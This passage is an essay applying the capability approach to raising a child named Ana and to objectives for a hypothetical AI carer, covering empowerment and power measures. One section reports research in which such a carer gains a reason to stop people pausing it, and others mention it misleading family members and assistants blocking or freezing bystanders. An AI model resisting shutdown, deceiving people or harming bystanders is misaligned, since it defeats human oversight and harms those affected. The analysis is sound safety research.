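Nussbaum (2011) notes in *Creating Capabilities* that Sen uses neither a definite list of capabilities nor a threshold, a minimum level that everyone should reach. Sen thinks the people concerned should decide by public discussion which capabilities matter, and that a list written by philosophers would ignore what those people value.

He also thinks that partial agreement is often enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four views on how much literacy should count relative to health: a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much. People who hold these views disagree about the number, but all of them would choose two units of health and one of literacy over the reverse. The same reasoning works for Ana. Suppose again that Training gives her 9 for music and 1 for friendship, while Play gives her 5 for each. If music counts *r* times as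 much as friendship, Training is better only if

9*r* + 1 > 5*r* + 5, which means *r* > 1

Four relatives who put *r* between a fifth and a half can disagree about the number and still all choose Play. But if her grandmother puts it at 2, the family no longer agrees on what to choose, and more discussion may not resolve the disagreement.

Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice has to commit to a specific account of what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She proposes ten central capabilities, which Dixon and Nussbaum (2012) reproduce in *Children's Rights and a Capabilities Approach*. The last column of the table below applies them to Ana.

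| Capability | What it includes | Ana at three |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Adults have to secure it for her |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | She gets her vaccinations whether or not she agrees |
| Bodily integrity | Safety from assault, free movement, sexual and reproductive choice | Safety now, movement as far as the garden gate, the rest much later |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, art, reasoning, pleasant experiences | Songs, stories and endless questions |
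| Emotions | Love, grief and attachment, without crippling fear | People who love her and whom she loves |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life | A few small choices, as practice |
| Affiliation | Living with others and being treated as an equal | Friends, and adults who don't humiliate her |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals and plants | Feeding the ducks |
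| Play | Laughter and recreation | As much as anyone |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property and work | Almost none, though her bear is hers |

Everyone is entitled to each of the ten capabilities up to a threshold, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If a country leaves some people below a threshold because it can't afford everything, Dixon and Nussbaum call this a failure of basic justice and expect the country to look for a long-term solution. Children have the same entitlement as adults because their dignity does not depend on talent or achievement. Nussbaum also extends the approach to people with severe cognitive disabilities and to animals.

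### A toddler and a full fridge

Colin Macleod objects that the capability approach presupposes an agent who can make autonomous decisions about how to use a capability, which a young child cannot. Leaving Ana to feed herself from a full fridge would be neglect, even though giving an adult the same freedom is a way of respecting her.

Sen considers the freedom the child will have later. He writes that the capabilities of adults are "deeply conditional on their experience as children". On this view, an adult who holds a child still for a measles vaccination restricts her freedom for a minute to protect much more of it over the following decades. In *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach to Education*, Saito (2003) writes that education can add to what a child is able to do and can also develop her judgement about how to use her abilities. For example, a girl who has learned to swim also needs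 to be able to judge whether a river is safe on a given day.

Nussbaum accepts that adults may require functionings of children, not just offer the opportunity for them. She defends compulsory schooling, compulsory health care, and an age of consent that protects children's bodies whatever the children want. Her reasons are that children are immature and that people often need to have done something as children to have the capability as adults. Dixon and Nussbaum cite her description of compulsory schooling as "a necessary prelude to adult capability".

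Ben will not grow up, so developing his adult capabilities can't be the reason for taking him to the beach. Adults decide for him because he is immature, but they need another basis for choosing what to do. Under Nussbaum's theory, he is entitled to play and affection because he has the same dignity as anyone else.

Schweiger and Graf deal with Ben more directly. They make achieved functionings the measure of justice for young children, partly because functionings prepare children for adulthood and partly because a good childhood requires them. Justice therefore requires that children actually be well nourished, not just that they have the opportunity to be. Having many options gives a toddler no real freedom, and having to choose might burden her. Capabilities become more important as children grow up, and in adulthood they replace functionings as the measure.

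Schweiger and Graf also give priority to functionings that lead to others, such as good health. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who introduced the idea, call these fertile. They call a disadvantage corrosive if it spreads to other parts of life, as alcoholism does. Removing the cause may not repair the damage, and a recovered alcoholic, for example, may still need to rebuild his self-worth. If having no friends at four makes it harder to find any at ten, then a carer checking on Ana one year at a time would underestimate the harm Training does. Whether early friendlessness has this effect is a question for psychologists, as Schweiger and Graf would agree.

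Their theory is about justice, so it covers what a society owes its children rather than everything that is good for them. They reject happiness as a guide to justice because children adapt to their circumstances, and they suggest mental health as a better indicator. This approach is reasonable for a government comparing thousands of children, but a carer that aimed only to meet such standards could give Ana a healthy, well-schooled and rather dull childhood.

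### Growing into choice

Children gain the ability to choose gradually. Schweiger's *What Kind of Functionings Matter for Global Justice for Children?* (2021) borrows Andrew Franklin-Hall's distinction between local autonomy, which covers small matters such as clothes and hobbies, and global autonomy, which covers decisions that shape a life, such as whom to marry or what work to do. Children can manage some of the small decisions early. For any decision, Schweiger would have adults consider how well the child can decide, what she needs for her development, how bad a mistake would be, whether she could reverse it and who would help her if it went wrong. Ana would be cold only until lunchtime if she picked the wrong jumper, but leaving school at seven might harm her for the rest of her life.

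The child's ability is not decisive even then. Some fifteen-year-olds reason as well as many adults, but Schweiger accepts Franklin-Hall's argument that young people benefit from a period of gaining experience before they take charge of their lives.

Children also have to practise choosing. Dixon and Nussbaum want children to have as much freedom to decide as their actual or potential capacity for reasoned choice allows. Following the legal scholar Emily Buss, they think young children need to make some decisions of their own within safe limits. A carer that made every choice for Ana would deprive her of this practice, even if it made each choice perfectly.

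The economist Mario Biggeri and others describe a child's development as a process of evolving capabilities. A child starts with certain functionings, the things she already is and does. Together with her abilities, her family's resources and the rules around her, these determine what she could do next. Whatever she then does becomes the starting point for the next round. A girl who is at ease in the water can learn to swim, and once she can swim she can go to the lake with her friends, where she may discover rowing. Parents' capabilities affect every stage, because a mother's health and education influence her child's. A carer might therefore do more for a child by giving her mother time to finish a course than by teaching the child anything.

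### Asking children what belongs on the list

If the people concerned should decide which capabilities matter, children should have a say in the list of capabilities for children. Biggeri had drawn up a list of 14 from earlier lists and research by United Nations agencies. In *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities* (2006), Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues tested whether children would name the same ones. They interviewed 104 delegates aged 11 to 17 at a children's congress on child labour in Florence. More than half of the delegates had worked.

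Interviewers first asked which opportunities in life are most important for a child to have. They did not read out the list, and they sorted the answers into its categories afterwards. Their next question was how important each opportunity had been in the delegate's own life. They then asked how important it was for children in general, hoping this order would help delegates look beyond their own experience. Finally, each delegate picked the three most important opportunities. The table gives some of the results.

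| Capability | Named without prompting | Chosen among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 89% | 73% |
| Love and care | 48% | 52% |
| Leisure | 35% | 24% |
| Life and physical health | 30% | 35% |
| Freedom from exploitation | 12% | 25% |
| Mobility | 4% | 0% |

All 14 capabilities passed the test that Biggeri and colleagues had set in advance, but the test only required one delegate to name a capability and a majority to call it important. About 20 delegates also suggested things that did not seem to fit the list, and the researchers later absorbed these into the existing categories. The study is good evidence that older children can think sensibly about what children need, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete. Education might have led by less in a group that wasn't campaigning against child labour.

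Among the 55 delegates from developing countries, 38 per cent put leisure in their top three, compared with 8 per cent of the 49 from developed countries. These groups are small, but if people always adapted to what they lacked, children with less leisure would care less about it, and these delegates seem to care more. Adaptive preferences are a real danger, but a carer shouldn't assume that every deprived child has them.

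None of the delegates was under 11. A focus group of eight teenagers, aged 13 to 16, discussed younger children and concluded that those under six have little or no autonomy in most areas, with leisure as the main exception. This fits Ana, who can choose between the blocks and the drum. But the conclusion is teenagers' opinion about toddlers, and no survey of this kind will get a list from Ana herself.

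### Options that a child thinks are not for her

Mia might have working legs, a bicycle, a quiet road and parents who would let her ride, but still believe that cycling is not for girls. Ferracioli and Terlazzo would say that she lacks the capability to cycle. On their view, a person who gives something up because she doesn't see herself as entitled to it never really had the option.

Ferracioli and Terlazzo's main example is Polly, who belongs to a religious community that thinks rape cannot occur within marriage. The law would protect her if she refused her husband, and her community would not threaten her for going to court. But she does not think she is entitled to refuse, so the protection does nothing for her. They conclude that anyone who cares about capabilities has to educate children for autonomy, which includes the critical ability and self-esteem to see other ways of life as ones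 they may choose. Children need not choose them. A gay teenager who knows he could live openly may still decide against it because he cares about his religion.

Many religious parents would object to educating children for autonomy. Nussbaum herself rejects any official doctrine that self-directed lives are better, because it would fail to respect citizens who value obedience. Ferracioli and Terlazzo reply that autonomy need not be good in itself. They claim only that autonomous people are less likely to miss out on what they have reason to value, even if that turns out to be obedience. They also assign this education to public schools, so that parents don't have to teach what they believe to be wrong. An AI carer would be in an awkward position, since it would be doing a teacher's work in the parents' home.

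The argument is persuasive about Polly, but its test is hard to apply because, from the outside, a woman who has never considered refusing looks much like one who has considered it and decided not to. It is easier for a carer to act early, for example by making sure that Mia meets women who cycle before she makes up her mind about what girls do.

### The right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that others should not close off important life choices before the children reach adulthood. He described it as a right that adults hold in trust. A three-year-old girl can't decide whether to have children, but a surgeon who sterilised her would already have violated her right to decide. Feinberg thought parents should send a child into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

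Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that nobody can keep every option open for a child, and that trying to would be a poor way to raise one even if it were possible. A girl who practises the violin seriously has less time for gymnastics. Play may rule out a career as a soloist about as firmly as Training rules out most other careers. Schweiger and Graf, who cite Mills among others, agree that growing up always involves such trade-offs. They add that many good adult lives cannot be compared on a single scale, so maximising a child's prospects is probably not a coherent aim.

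More options are not always better, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a tenth brand of washing powder matters far less than a vote. It also gives Sen's example of eradicating malaria, which makes people freer even though it removes the option of living in a malarial area. Counting opportunities would also be a bad guide for Ana's carer. Half an hour a week on each of ten instruments would let her try all ten but might leave her unable to play any. Some things also take commitment. A girl whose family speaks one language at home and sings in it every evening has something that a girl who knows a few phrases of twelve languages lacks.

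Feinberg derived the right from rights that adults have, but Joseph Millum (2014) argued that this derivation fails. Adult rights of this sort mostly protect people from interference. A woman's right to choose her occupation means that nobody may ban her from joining an orchestra, but it does not entitle her to the skill she needs to get in. It is hard to see how such a right could give a child a claim to violin lessons.

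These objections defeat the demand for as many options as possible, but not the case against the surgeon. Adults need a very good reason to close an important option permanently, and a child should grow up with a reasonable range of them. But Feinberg's right does not settle which options are important or how many are enough. A carer needs something like Nussbaum's list to decide the first and a threshold to decide the second.

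### How far the protection could spread

Almost anything a three-year-old does has some effect on what she will be able to do at thirty. So a carer that required functionings for the sake of later capabilities could find a reason to control her diet, her friends, her bedtime stories and the way she holds a crayon.

Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, raises this worry about the approach in general. Capability theorists usually present required functionings as exceptions. Claassen derives five more or less unavoidable categories of exception from Nussbaum's own statements and argues that some of them tend to expand. For instance, a man who smokes endangers his future capabilities, so a government committed to protecting those capabilities has a reason to stop him. If enough cases are like this, required functionings are no longer exceptions.

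Claassen thinks that whether this tendency stays in check depends on how high the thresholds are, how long the list is, and how the theory treats people who lose capabilities through their own choices. Lower thresholds and a shorter list would protect both Ana and the smoker, but holding people responsible for their choices would protect only the smoker, because a toddler isn't responsible for hers. Ana therefore lacks this limit on interference at the age when adults have the most power over her, and she gains it only gradually.

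Human carers also get tired. A father with three children and a job overlooks a lot, so his children get some freedom. An AI carer that monitored 14 capabilities all day would overlook nothing unless its developers had told it to. The developers would do better to give it a few modest thresholds and tell it to leave Ana alone once she is above them.

### Ana's three routines

Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs counts heavily against Training. If the threshold for each good is 3 out of 10, Play passes with 5 for music and 5 for friendship. Training fails because it scores 1 for friendship, and its 9 for music can't make up for that. Soothing probably fails too. Ana is comfortable and loved, but a child who watches videos whenever she asks has little time left for running about or making friends.

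The result depends on the threshold. At 6, Play fails as well, and at 1, Training passes. Schweiger and Graf suggest considering both what children in the same society typically achieve and an absolute minimum. Comparing children with their peers works well for reading, because a child who falls behind her classmates will struggle later, but less well for play. If most children in Ana's town spent their afternoons in front of a screen, the typical level would make Soothing look adequate.

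Above the thresholds, the approach gives little guidance beyond letting people choose. Suppose that Ana comes to love the violin, practises for an hour a day and sees her friends at weekends. Nussbaum's list neither forbids nor requires this. At three, Ana can reasonably decide whether to pick up the violin this afternoon. At ten, she could decide to give up lessons, perhaps after a term's break in case she changes her mind, but not to give up school. No capability theorist has found an age at which such decisions pass to the child, and Schweiger's criteria suggest that there is no single age.

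A soloist's career is a hard case because Ana may need to start practising seriously years before she is old enough to decide whether she wants one. Somebody else therefore has to decide whether she starts, and the most her carer can do for her freedom is to make sure she could stop and still have friends and other things she is good at.

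## Can capability be written as an objective for a machine?

Most parents would understand the aim of making sure that Ana could give up the violin and still have a good life. A developer who wants an AI carer to pursue that aim has to define "could" precisely enough for a machine to use. Some researchers have turned the capability approach into conditions that an AI system should meet, and others have looked for a single number that it could try to increase.

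### When does a system benefit someone?

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is what she has, s is the society she lives in, c is what she is like, and f is the way she uses what she has. For Mia, x includes the bicycle, s includes the road full of lorries, and c includes her sense of balance. Her freedom is the set of combinations of functionings she could reach by choosing differently. Her *real* freedom is the part of that set in which she reaches a minimum level of each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities.

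On this account, an AI system may affect someone only if it leaves her some real freedom, meaning at least one available life above every threshold, and something at least as good, by her own considered values, as each of the best lives now open to her. These conditions only rule out wrongs. To give her a meaningful benefit, the system must improve either her real freedom, for instance by lifting her above a threshold, or the best lives open to her. A smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones lets them do something new, but for most people it improves neither their real freedom nor their best available lives.

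London and Heidari allow some paternalism. For example, if a woman who wants to go uptown absent-mindedly steps onto a downtown train, her friend may pull her off. This is justified because the friend knows what the woman would choose by her own values, the woman is missing a fact that would change her mind, there is no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm harms her less than taking the wrong train would.

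London and Heidari contrast assistance with five kinds of failure. The examples in the table concern an elderly woman whose son installs a monitoring system in her home. The first three examples follow their paper, and the last two are invented.

| Failure | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Steering someone for her own good when the four conditions do not hold | The son puts her safety first, but she cares more about privacy |
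| Coercion | Using force, or threatening to make her worse off, without any right to | He says he will stop helping her unless she accepts the system |
| Deception | Controlling what she knows so that she chooses differently | He hides how much the system records |
| Exploitation | Using her for someone else's material gain | The manufacturer sells the recordings |
| Domination | Having enough power over her that she does what another person wants, whatever her own values | She now asks her son before she does anything |

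London and Heidari restrict their account to adults who are competent to decide for themselves, and much of it does not apply to Ana. A three-year-old has no considered values by which to rank the lives open to her, so nobody who pulls her back from the kerb can claim to be following them. Every carer of a small child also has the kind of power that the definition of domination describes. The thresholds do apply to Ana, so an AI carer should not push her below one, and it benefits her by lifting her above one. But London and Heidari treat a person's characteristics as fixed at the moment she chooses, whereas bringing up a child consists largely of changing them. They also offer their framework as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say that they do not currently intend anyone to run it as code.

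### Influence measured in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a number in 2005. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much a person's own actions determine what happens next. It uses mutual information, which is the amount that one thing reveals about another:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is her action, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. H is uncertainty measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure an observer would be about S′ before seeing her action, and the second is how unsure the observer would be after seeing it. Empowerment is the largest possible difference between the two terms, over all the ways she might choose among her actions.

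Suppose Ana is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to take any door, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up and has none after seeing which door she opens, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the doors are locked, it is zero. It is also zero if her carer picks her up and puts her in a random room whatever she does, even though the outcomes are as varied as before. Unreliable controls fall in between. A light switch that does the opposite of what she wants 11 per cent of the time gives her about half a bit.

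A machine can estimate Ana's capability without knowing what she wants, which is much of the appeal of capability as an objective for a being without settled preferences. This objective also gives the carer no direct incentive to make her easier to please.

### Helping people without knowing their goals

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested an assistant that tried to increase a person's empowerment. In one simulation, blocks hemmed in a person at the centre of a small grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. The person reached the goal every time, in an average of 4.8 steps. With an assistant that guessed the goal from the person's movements, the average fell to 2.6 steps when there were only two candidates and one of them was right. When every square was a candidate, the person reached the goal only half the time, because the assistant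 sometimes put a block on it.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a computer copilot. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one given an extra reward for empowerment. To save time, they used a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final position varied under random steering. When they gave this reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many landing places within reach but stopped the player from landing. Mills had made much the same complaint about parents who try to keep every option open.

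*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) compares its assistant to a good parent, who prepares a child to make important decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. It measures the influence a person has through her actual behaviour, which is easier to estimate than the most influence she could have. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with this assistant, 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward and 69 with one that acted at random. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which seems implausible for a child.

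*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help programmers. Such assistants often write a long block of code containing one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find. Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, cut each at a random point and had a language model estimate how predictable the rest was. They trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that stayed predictable enough and then stop. The programmer gives up little influence by leaving the obvious parts to the assistant, and reaches the next real decision sooner.

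In a test on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer, one assistant trained this way helped the simulated programmer solve 17.6 per cent of them, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative version of the same model. Eighteen people then used an empowering assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, for 15 minutes each. Fourteen said they would enjoy the empowering assistant more, and participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the untrained model's. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

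The results are encouraging for programmers, but the training method would work badly for a child. It relies on how predictable a person's actions are, which only sets an upper limit on their influence. Ana's scribbles, for example, are hard to predict but change almost nothing. Her next action is also often predictable because she is practising it. An adult who has typed the same opening lines hundreds of times loses nothing if a machine types them, but a three-year-old whose carer always does up her buttons doesn't learn to do them up herself.

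### Power as the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that mutual information has no clear connection with achieving goals. They replace it with a measure they call power, which is inspired by Sen.

The calculation starts from a set of possible goals. A goal is any condition that a person might want the world to be in, such as Ana being at the beach. For each goal, the system estimates the chance C that it will come about if the person pursues it:

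C = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise C = γ × (expected C one step later)

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The expectation depends on how other people and the AI system behave, and on how she would act if she had that goal, including the mistakes she would make.

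Her power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

If Ana can be certain of reaching any one of four goals, the squared probabilities sum to 4, which gives her 2 bits of power. If she has eight possible goals and an even chance of reaching whichever she picks, each goal adds a quarter, so the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. Without the squaring, the eight uncertain goals would also have given her 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham want a person with two certain options to count as more powerful than one whose two options are coin tosses, and this requires an exponent above 1. They choose 2 partly for symmetry. If one of eight outcomes happens at random whatever she does, her power is −3 bits, the negative of the 3 bits she would have if she could pick any of the eight.

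Because the measure allows for mistakes, adding options does not always raise the score. Heitzig and Potham describe a chooser with the same β that appears in the formula for inferring preferences from behaviour, and find that the best number of options is about e^β − 1. The table compares a child who takes the thing she wants eight times as often as any one alternative (e^β = 8) with a child who chooses at random.

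| Options | Chance that the first child gets what she wants | Her power in bits | Power of the random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 1.19 | −2.8 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −4.3 |
| 50 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −5.6 |

Seven options are best for the first child, and fifty leave her slightly worse off than having no choice. This is a sensible result, but the child who chooses at random does best with one option, so a carer that considered only her present power would take every choice away from her. The full objective also counts future power, so it could favour giving her choices if the system's model included how children learn to choose.

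Similar reasoning applies to dangerous objects. A pair of scissors lets a child do new things today but could injure her and reduce what she can do later. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal proof, that their system would hand over the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them that way, and that it would be even more cautious about the means of harming others. Parents are similarly careful with scissors, but they also want to spare the child pain. The measure counts an injury only by the abilities it takes away, so a burn that hurt badly for a week and then healed would reduce Ana's power very little, as would an afternoon spent crying.

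### What would a newborn score?

A newborn has very little empowerment in Klyubin's sense. She can cry or stay quiet, so if her carer comes when she cries, she has at most 1 bit at any moment. Keeping her warm, talking to her and feeding her well add almost nothing to that now. A developer could easily raise her empowerment by wiring up her cot so that each of four kicks turned on a different coloured light. That would give her 2 bits, twice what she gets from being able to call her carer.

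Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a model of how the child would act on each possible goal. For adults, developers could learn this from data about what people do when they want to catch a train or change jobs. A newborn behaves the same way whichever goal the model gives her. Suppose the goals exclude one another, such as being in her cot, in her pram or on her mother's lap at noon. Her chances of reaching them then add up to no more than 1, and so do the squares of those chances, which means her power cannot rise above zero. It reaches zero only if one of the outcomes, no matter which, is certain. By this measure, the best a carer could do for her would be to keep to a rigid timetable.

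The answer changes if the goals can all hold at once. If a carer makes certain that the baby is fed, warm, clean and held, all four goals are certain and the baby scores 2 bits without doing anything. This is because the formula counts the chance that a goal comes about, whoever brings it about. So the same baby with the same care can score 0 or 2 bits, depending on how somebody wrote the list of goals.

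Looking further ahead helps only if the discount is small. Suppose a baby is certain to reach some goal at the age of 20 if she pursues it. With a discount of 10 per cent a year, C is about 0.12 and its square about 0.015, so 68 such goals would count as much as one she can reach today. At 1 per cent a year, it would take only one and a half. The model would also have to predict what a newborn who "wanted" to be a doctor would do for the next twenty years, which depends on how her carers bring her up.

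When Heitzig and Potham add up power over time, they give extra weight to the periods when a person has least. In the simplest version, each year adds 2 to the power of −*I* to a total that the system tries to keep small. Leaving discounting aside, a year in which Ana has 0 bits instead of 1 raises the total by as much as about four and a half adult years at 6 bits instead of 3 would lower it. This protects childhood strongly because children have little power, but it gives no credit for a summer being carefree.

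### Do all goals count equally?

Heitzig and Potham avoid a list like Nussbaum's because they think such a list is hard to compile and would require the machine to understand a great deal about what things mean to people. They hypothesize that a system that knows nothing about anyone's goals could still be safe and useful.

A drawback is that every goal on the list counts equally. Suppose a developer lists 64 pictures that Ana could draw with her crayons and one goal of having a friend, and that all 65 are within her reach. Her power is log₂ 65, or 6.02 bits. If she loses the friend, it falls to 6.00. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals more finely than others can distort the measure. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the result would depend on how detailed the system's model of the world was, and a model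 with many crayons and few people in it would still undervalue the friend.

They also suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns a person's actual goals and gives those more weight. That could work for an adult, but someone else would have to choose the weights for Ana, and a developer who gave friendship more weight than crayons would be writing part of Nussbaum's list after all. The measure could still be useful as a limit. Heitzig and Potham point out that developers could, for instance, require that long-term power never fall while the system pursues some other aim. The measure seems better suited to that role in a child's life. A carer could aim at play, friendship and the rest, and treat a fall in what Ana was able to do as a sign that something had gone wrong.

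### A carer that the child cannot do without

If a carer can do almost anything for Ana, she can reach many goals as long as it keeps working. Her power may be high even though her own abilities remain poor, and switching the carer off would take most of that power away. Heitzig and Potham show that this gives the system a reason to protect itself. In their model, it usually prevents people from destroying it, but lets them pause it unless pauses are too likely or would reduce their power too much. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system running and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working only if the chance of her pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. Ana's parents might want to turn the carer off for a fortnight's holiday, and the more she relied on it, the stronger its reason to stop them would be.

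The proposed remedy is to make the carer plan as if, at every step, there were a small chance that it would stop working, or even start acting at random or trying to reduce people's power. If it assumes a 10 per cent chance of permanent breakdown each year, it has a 35 per cent chance of still working after ten years. A goal that Ana could reach at thirteen only with its help would then count for 0.35 squared, or 0.12, while one she could certainly reach without it would count for 1. The carer would therefore have a strong reason to teach her to cook. It would also have a reason to keep her parents closely involved, since a three-year-old who lost her carer would need other people more than she would need skills.

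This is a sensible precaution, and developers could probably add it to other objectives. Heitzig and Potham have not tested it on people or machines, and it depends on a failure rate that somebody has to choose. If the rate is too low, the carer will still let Ana depend on it, and if the rate is too high, the carer may push her to manage alone before she is ready.

### Brothers, sisters and parents

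Families also include people the carer is not there to serve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to such bystanders. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares scattered with boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over what happened next than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 layouts in each row.

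| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had told the assistant to harm the bystander. In some layouts it stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or blocked a narrow passage. In others the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, it sometimes did so whenever the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that increases empowerment already accounts for those movements, so it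 has less reason to freeze anyone. The figures in the last two rows therefore count somewhat in favour of empowerment over guessing what people want.

The same thing could happen at home. A carer assigned to Ana might leave her baby brother behind the stair gate all morning because nothing she wants is on his side of it. If it has inferred that she wants to finish her tower, it might keep her father talking in the kitchen so that he doesn't come in and announce lunch. The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response, whereas a baby would scream and a father might unplug the carer, so the percentages are a poor guide to real households. But the experiment does show that a machine can harm others simply because its objective leaves them out.

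Yang and colleagues trained a new assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but users reached their goals less often. Weighting both people equally was a choice, and there is no mathematical reason to make the same choice for a toddler, a baby and two tired adults.

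Heitzig and Potham instead give priority to whoever has least power. In the simplest version of their formula, a person with *I* bits of power adds 2 to the power of −*I* to a total that the system tries to keep small. A baby with 0 bits and a mother with 5 give 1 + 1/32, or about 1.03. If each had 1 bit, the total would be 1/2 + 1/2, or 1. The system would therefore reduce the goals within the mother's reach from 32 to two in order to give the baby a choice of two. Parents of newborns may accept a similar loss of freedom, but few would want a machine to impose it. Heitzig and Potham concede that this priority may look extreme, but defend it as a way of guaranteeing everyone some minimal rights. They also warn that their system might mislead people about one another if false beliefs would leave them better able to get what they want. For example, it might tell each of two sisters that the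 other has already agreed to share the swing.

Parents also give up options willingly. Myers and colleagues note that a couple with a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Ana's parents have probably made smaller sacrifices like this every day since she was born, and a carer that counted only their options would score each sacrifice as a loss.

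## When should the carer help, and when should it hold back?

Ana's parents make small sacrifices, such as standing in the hall while she struggles to tie her own shoes. Her father could tie them in ten seconds, but whether he should depends partly on what he is trying to do for her.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on caregiving, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as a relationship in which one person has resources that another lacks and gives them without expecting a return. Carers can do this with different aims. A nurse who gives an old man his medicine serves his objective interests. A daughter who lets her father keep eating unhealthy meals, because that is how he wants to live, serves his interests as he sees them. Other carers give someone the means to pursue goals that the person chooses. Gopnik and her colleagues find this last aim most vivid in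 the care of adolescents and of people who are ill.

Whether Ana's father ties her shoes depends on which of these aims he has. If he mainly wants her feet warm and dry, he will tie them. If he goes by what she wants, he will tie them when she holds out a foot and wait when she pushes his hand away. If he wants her to be able to run outside whenever she likes, he will let her practise tying them. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, Gopnik (2023) puts independence at the centre of parenthood, which she describes as turning a creature who cannot make decisions into one who can.

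*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) discusses a 1950 Ray Bradbury story in which an automated house feeds, washes and dresses a family. When the father proposes switching it off for a while, the children rebel, and one dreads having to "tie my own shoes instead of letting the shoe tier do it". Christian concludes that real care has to include helping people to stop needing it.

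### Planning for the time after the carer has gone

Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, has turned this idea into a mathematical objective. In most computer models of helping, one agent works out what another wants and immediately helps her get it. A carer built that way would keep tying Ana's shoes for her. *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes that a carer should instead maximise how well Ana does later, when she has to act alone.

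He outlines a version with two periods in Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, *The cognitive science of caregiving*. In the first period the carer and the learner interact, and in the second the carer has gone. If *k* stands for what the learner can do when the carer leaves, the carer looks for the policy that maximises

E[U₂(*k*)]

U₂ is the learner's utility in the second period, and *k* depends on what the carer did in the first. This explains why a good carer often creates chances to learn instead of doing what the child wants done, and why some exposure to manageable risks may prepare a child better than complete protection.

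Suppose that getting a shoe tied is worth 1. If the carer ties it, Ana gains 1 now but will succeed on only 0.2 of later occasions. If the carer lets her try, she gains 0 now, but her later success rate rises to 0.8. Over *n* later occasions without the carer, the totals are

Tie it for her: 1 + 0.2*n*

Let her try: 0.8*n*

Tying it for her scores higher if there is only one later occasion (1.2 to 0.8), but letting her try scores higher if there are two (1.6 to 1.4), and its lead grows with more occasions.

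These totals include today's shoe. Kleiman-Weiner's objective leaves it out because the carer is still there, so a carer following that objective would hold back even for the sake of a single later occasion. Taken literally, the objective has the same fault as the view that childhood is only preparation for adulthood, because Ben will not grow up and may never have a period without a carer. The obvious fix is to count both the time with a carer and the time without one.

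Once the present counts, tears count too. If trying costs Ana *f* in frustration and raises her later success rate by *g*, holding back is better when

*n* × *g* > 1 + *f*

The same carer should then act differently from one morning to the next, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Later success rate | Frustration now | Later occasions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm morning | Rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
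| Ana is tired and will cry | Rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| The laces are far too hard for her | Rises from 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 | 21 |
| Ana is eight months old | Stays at 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

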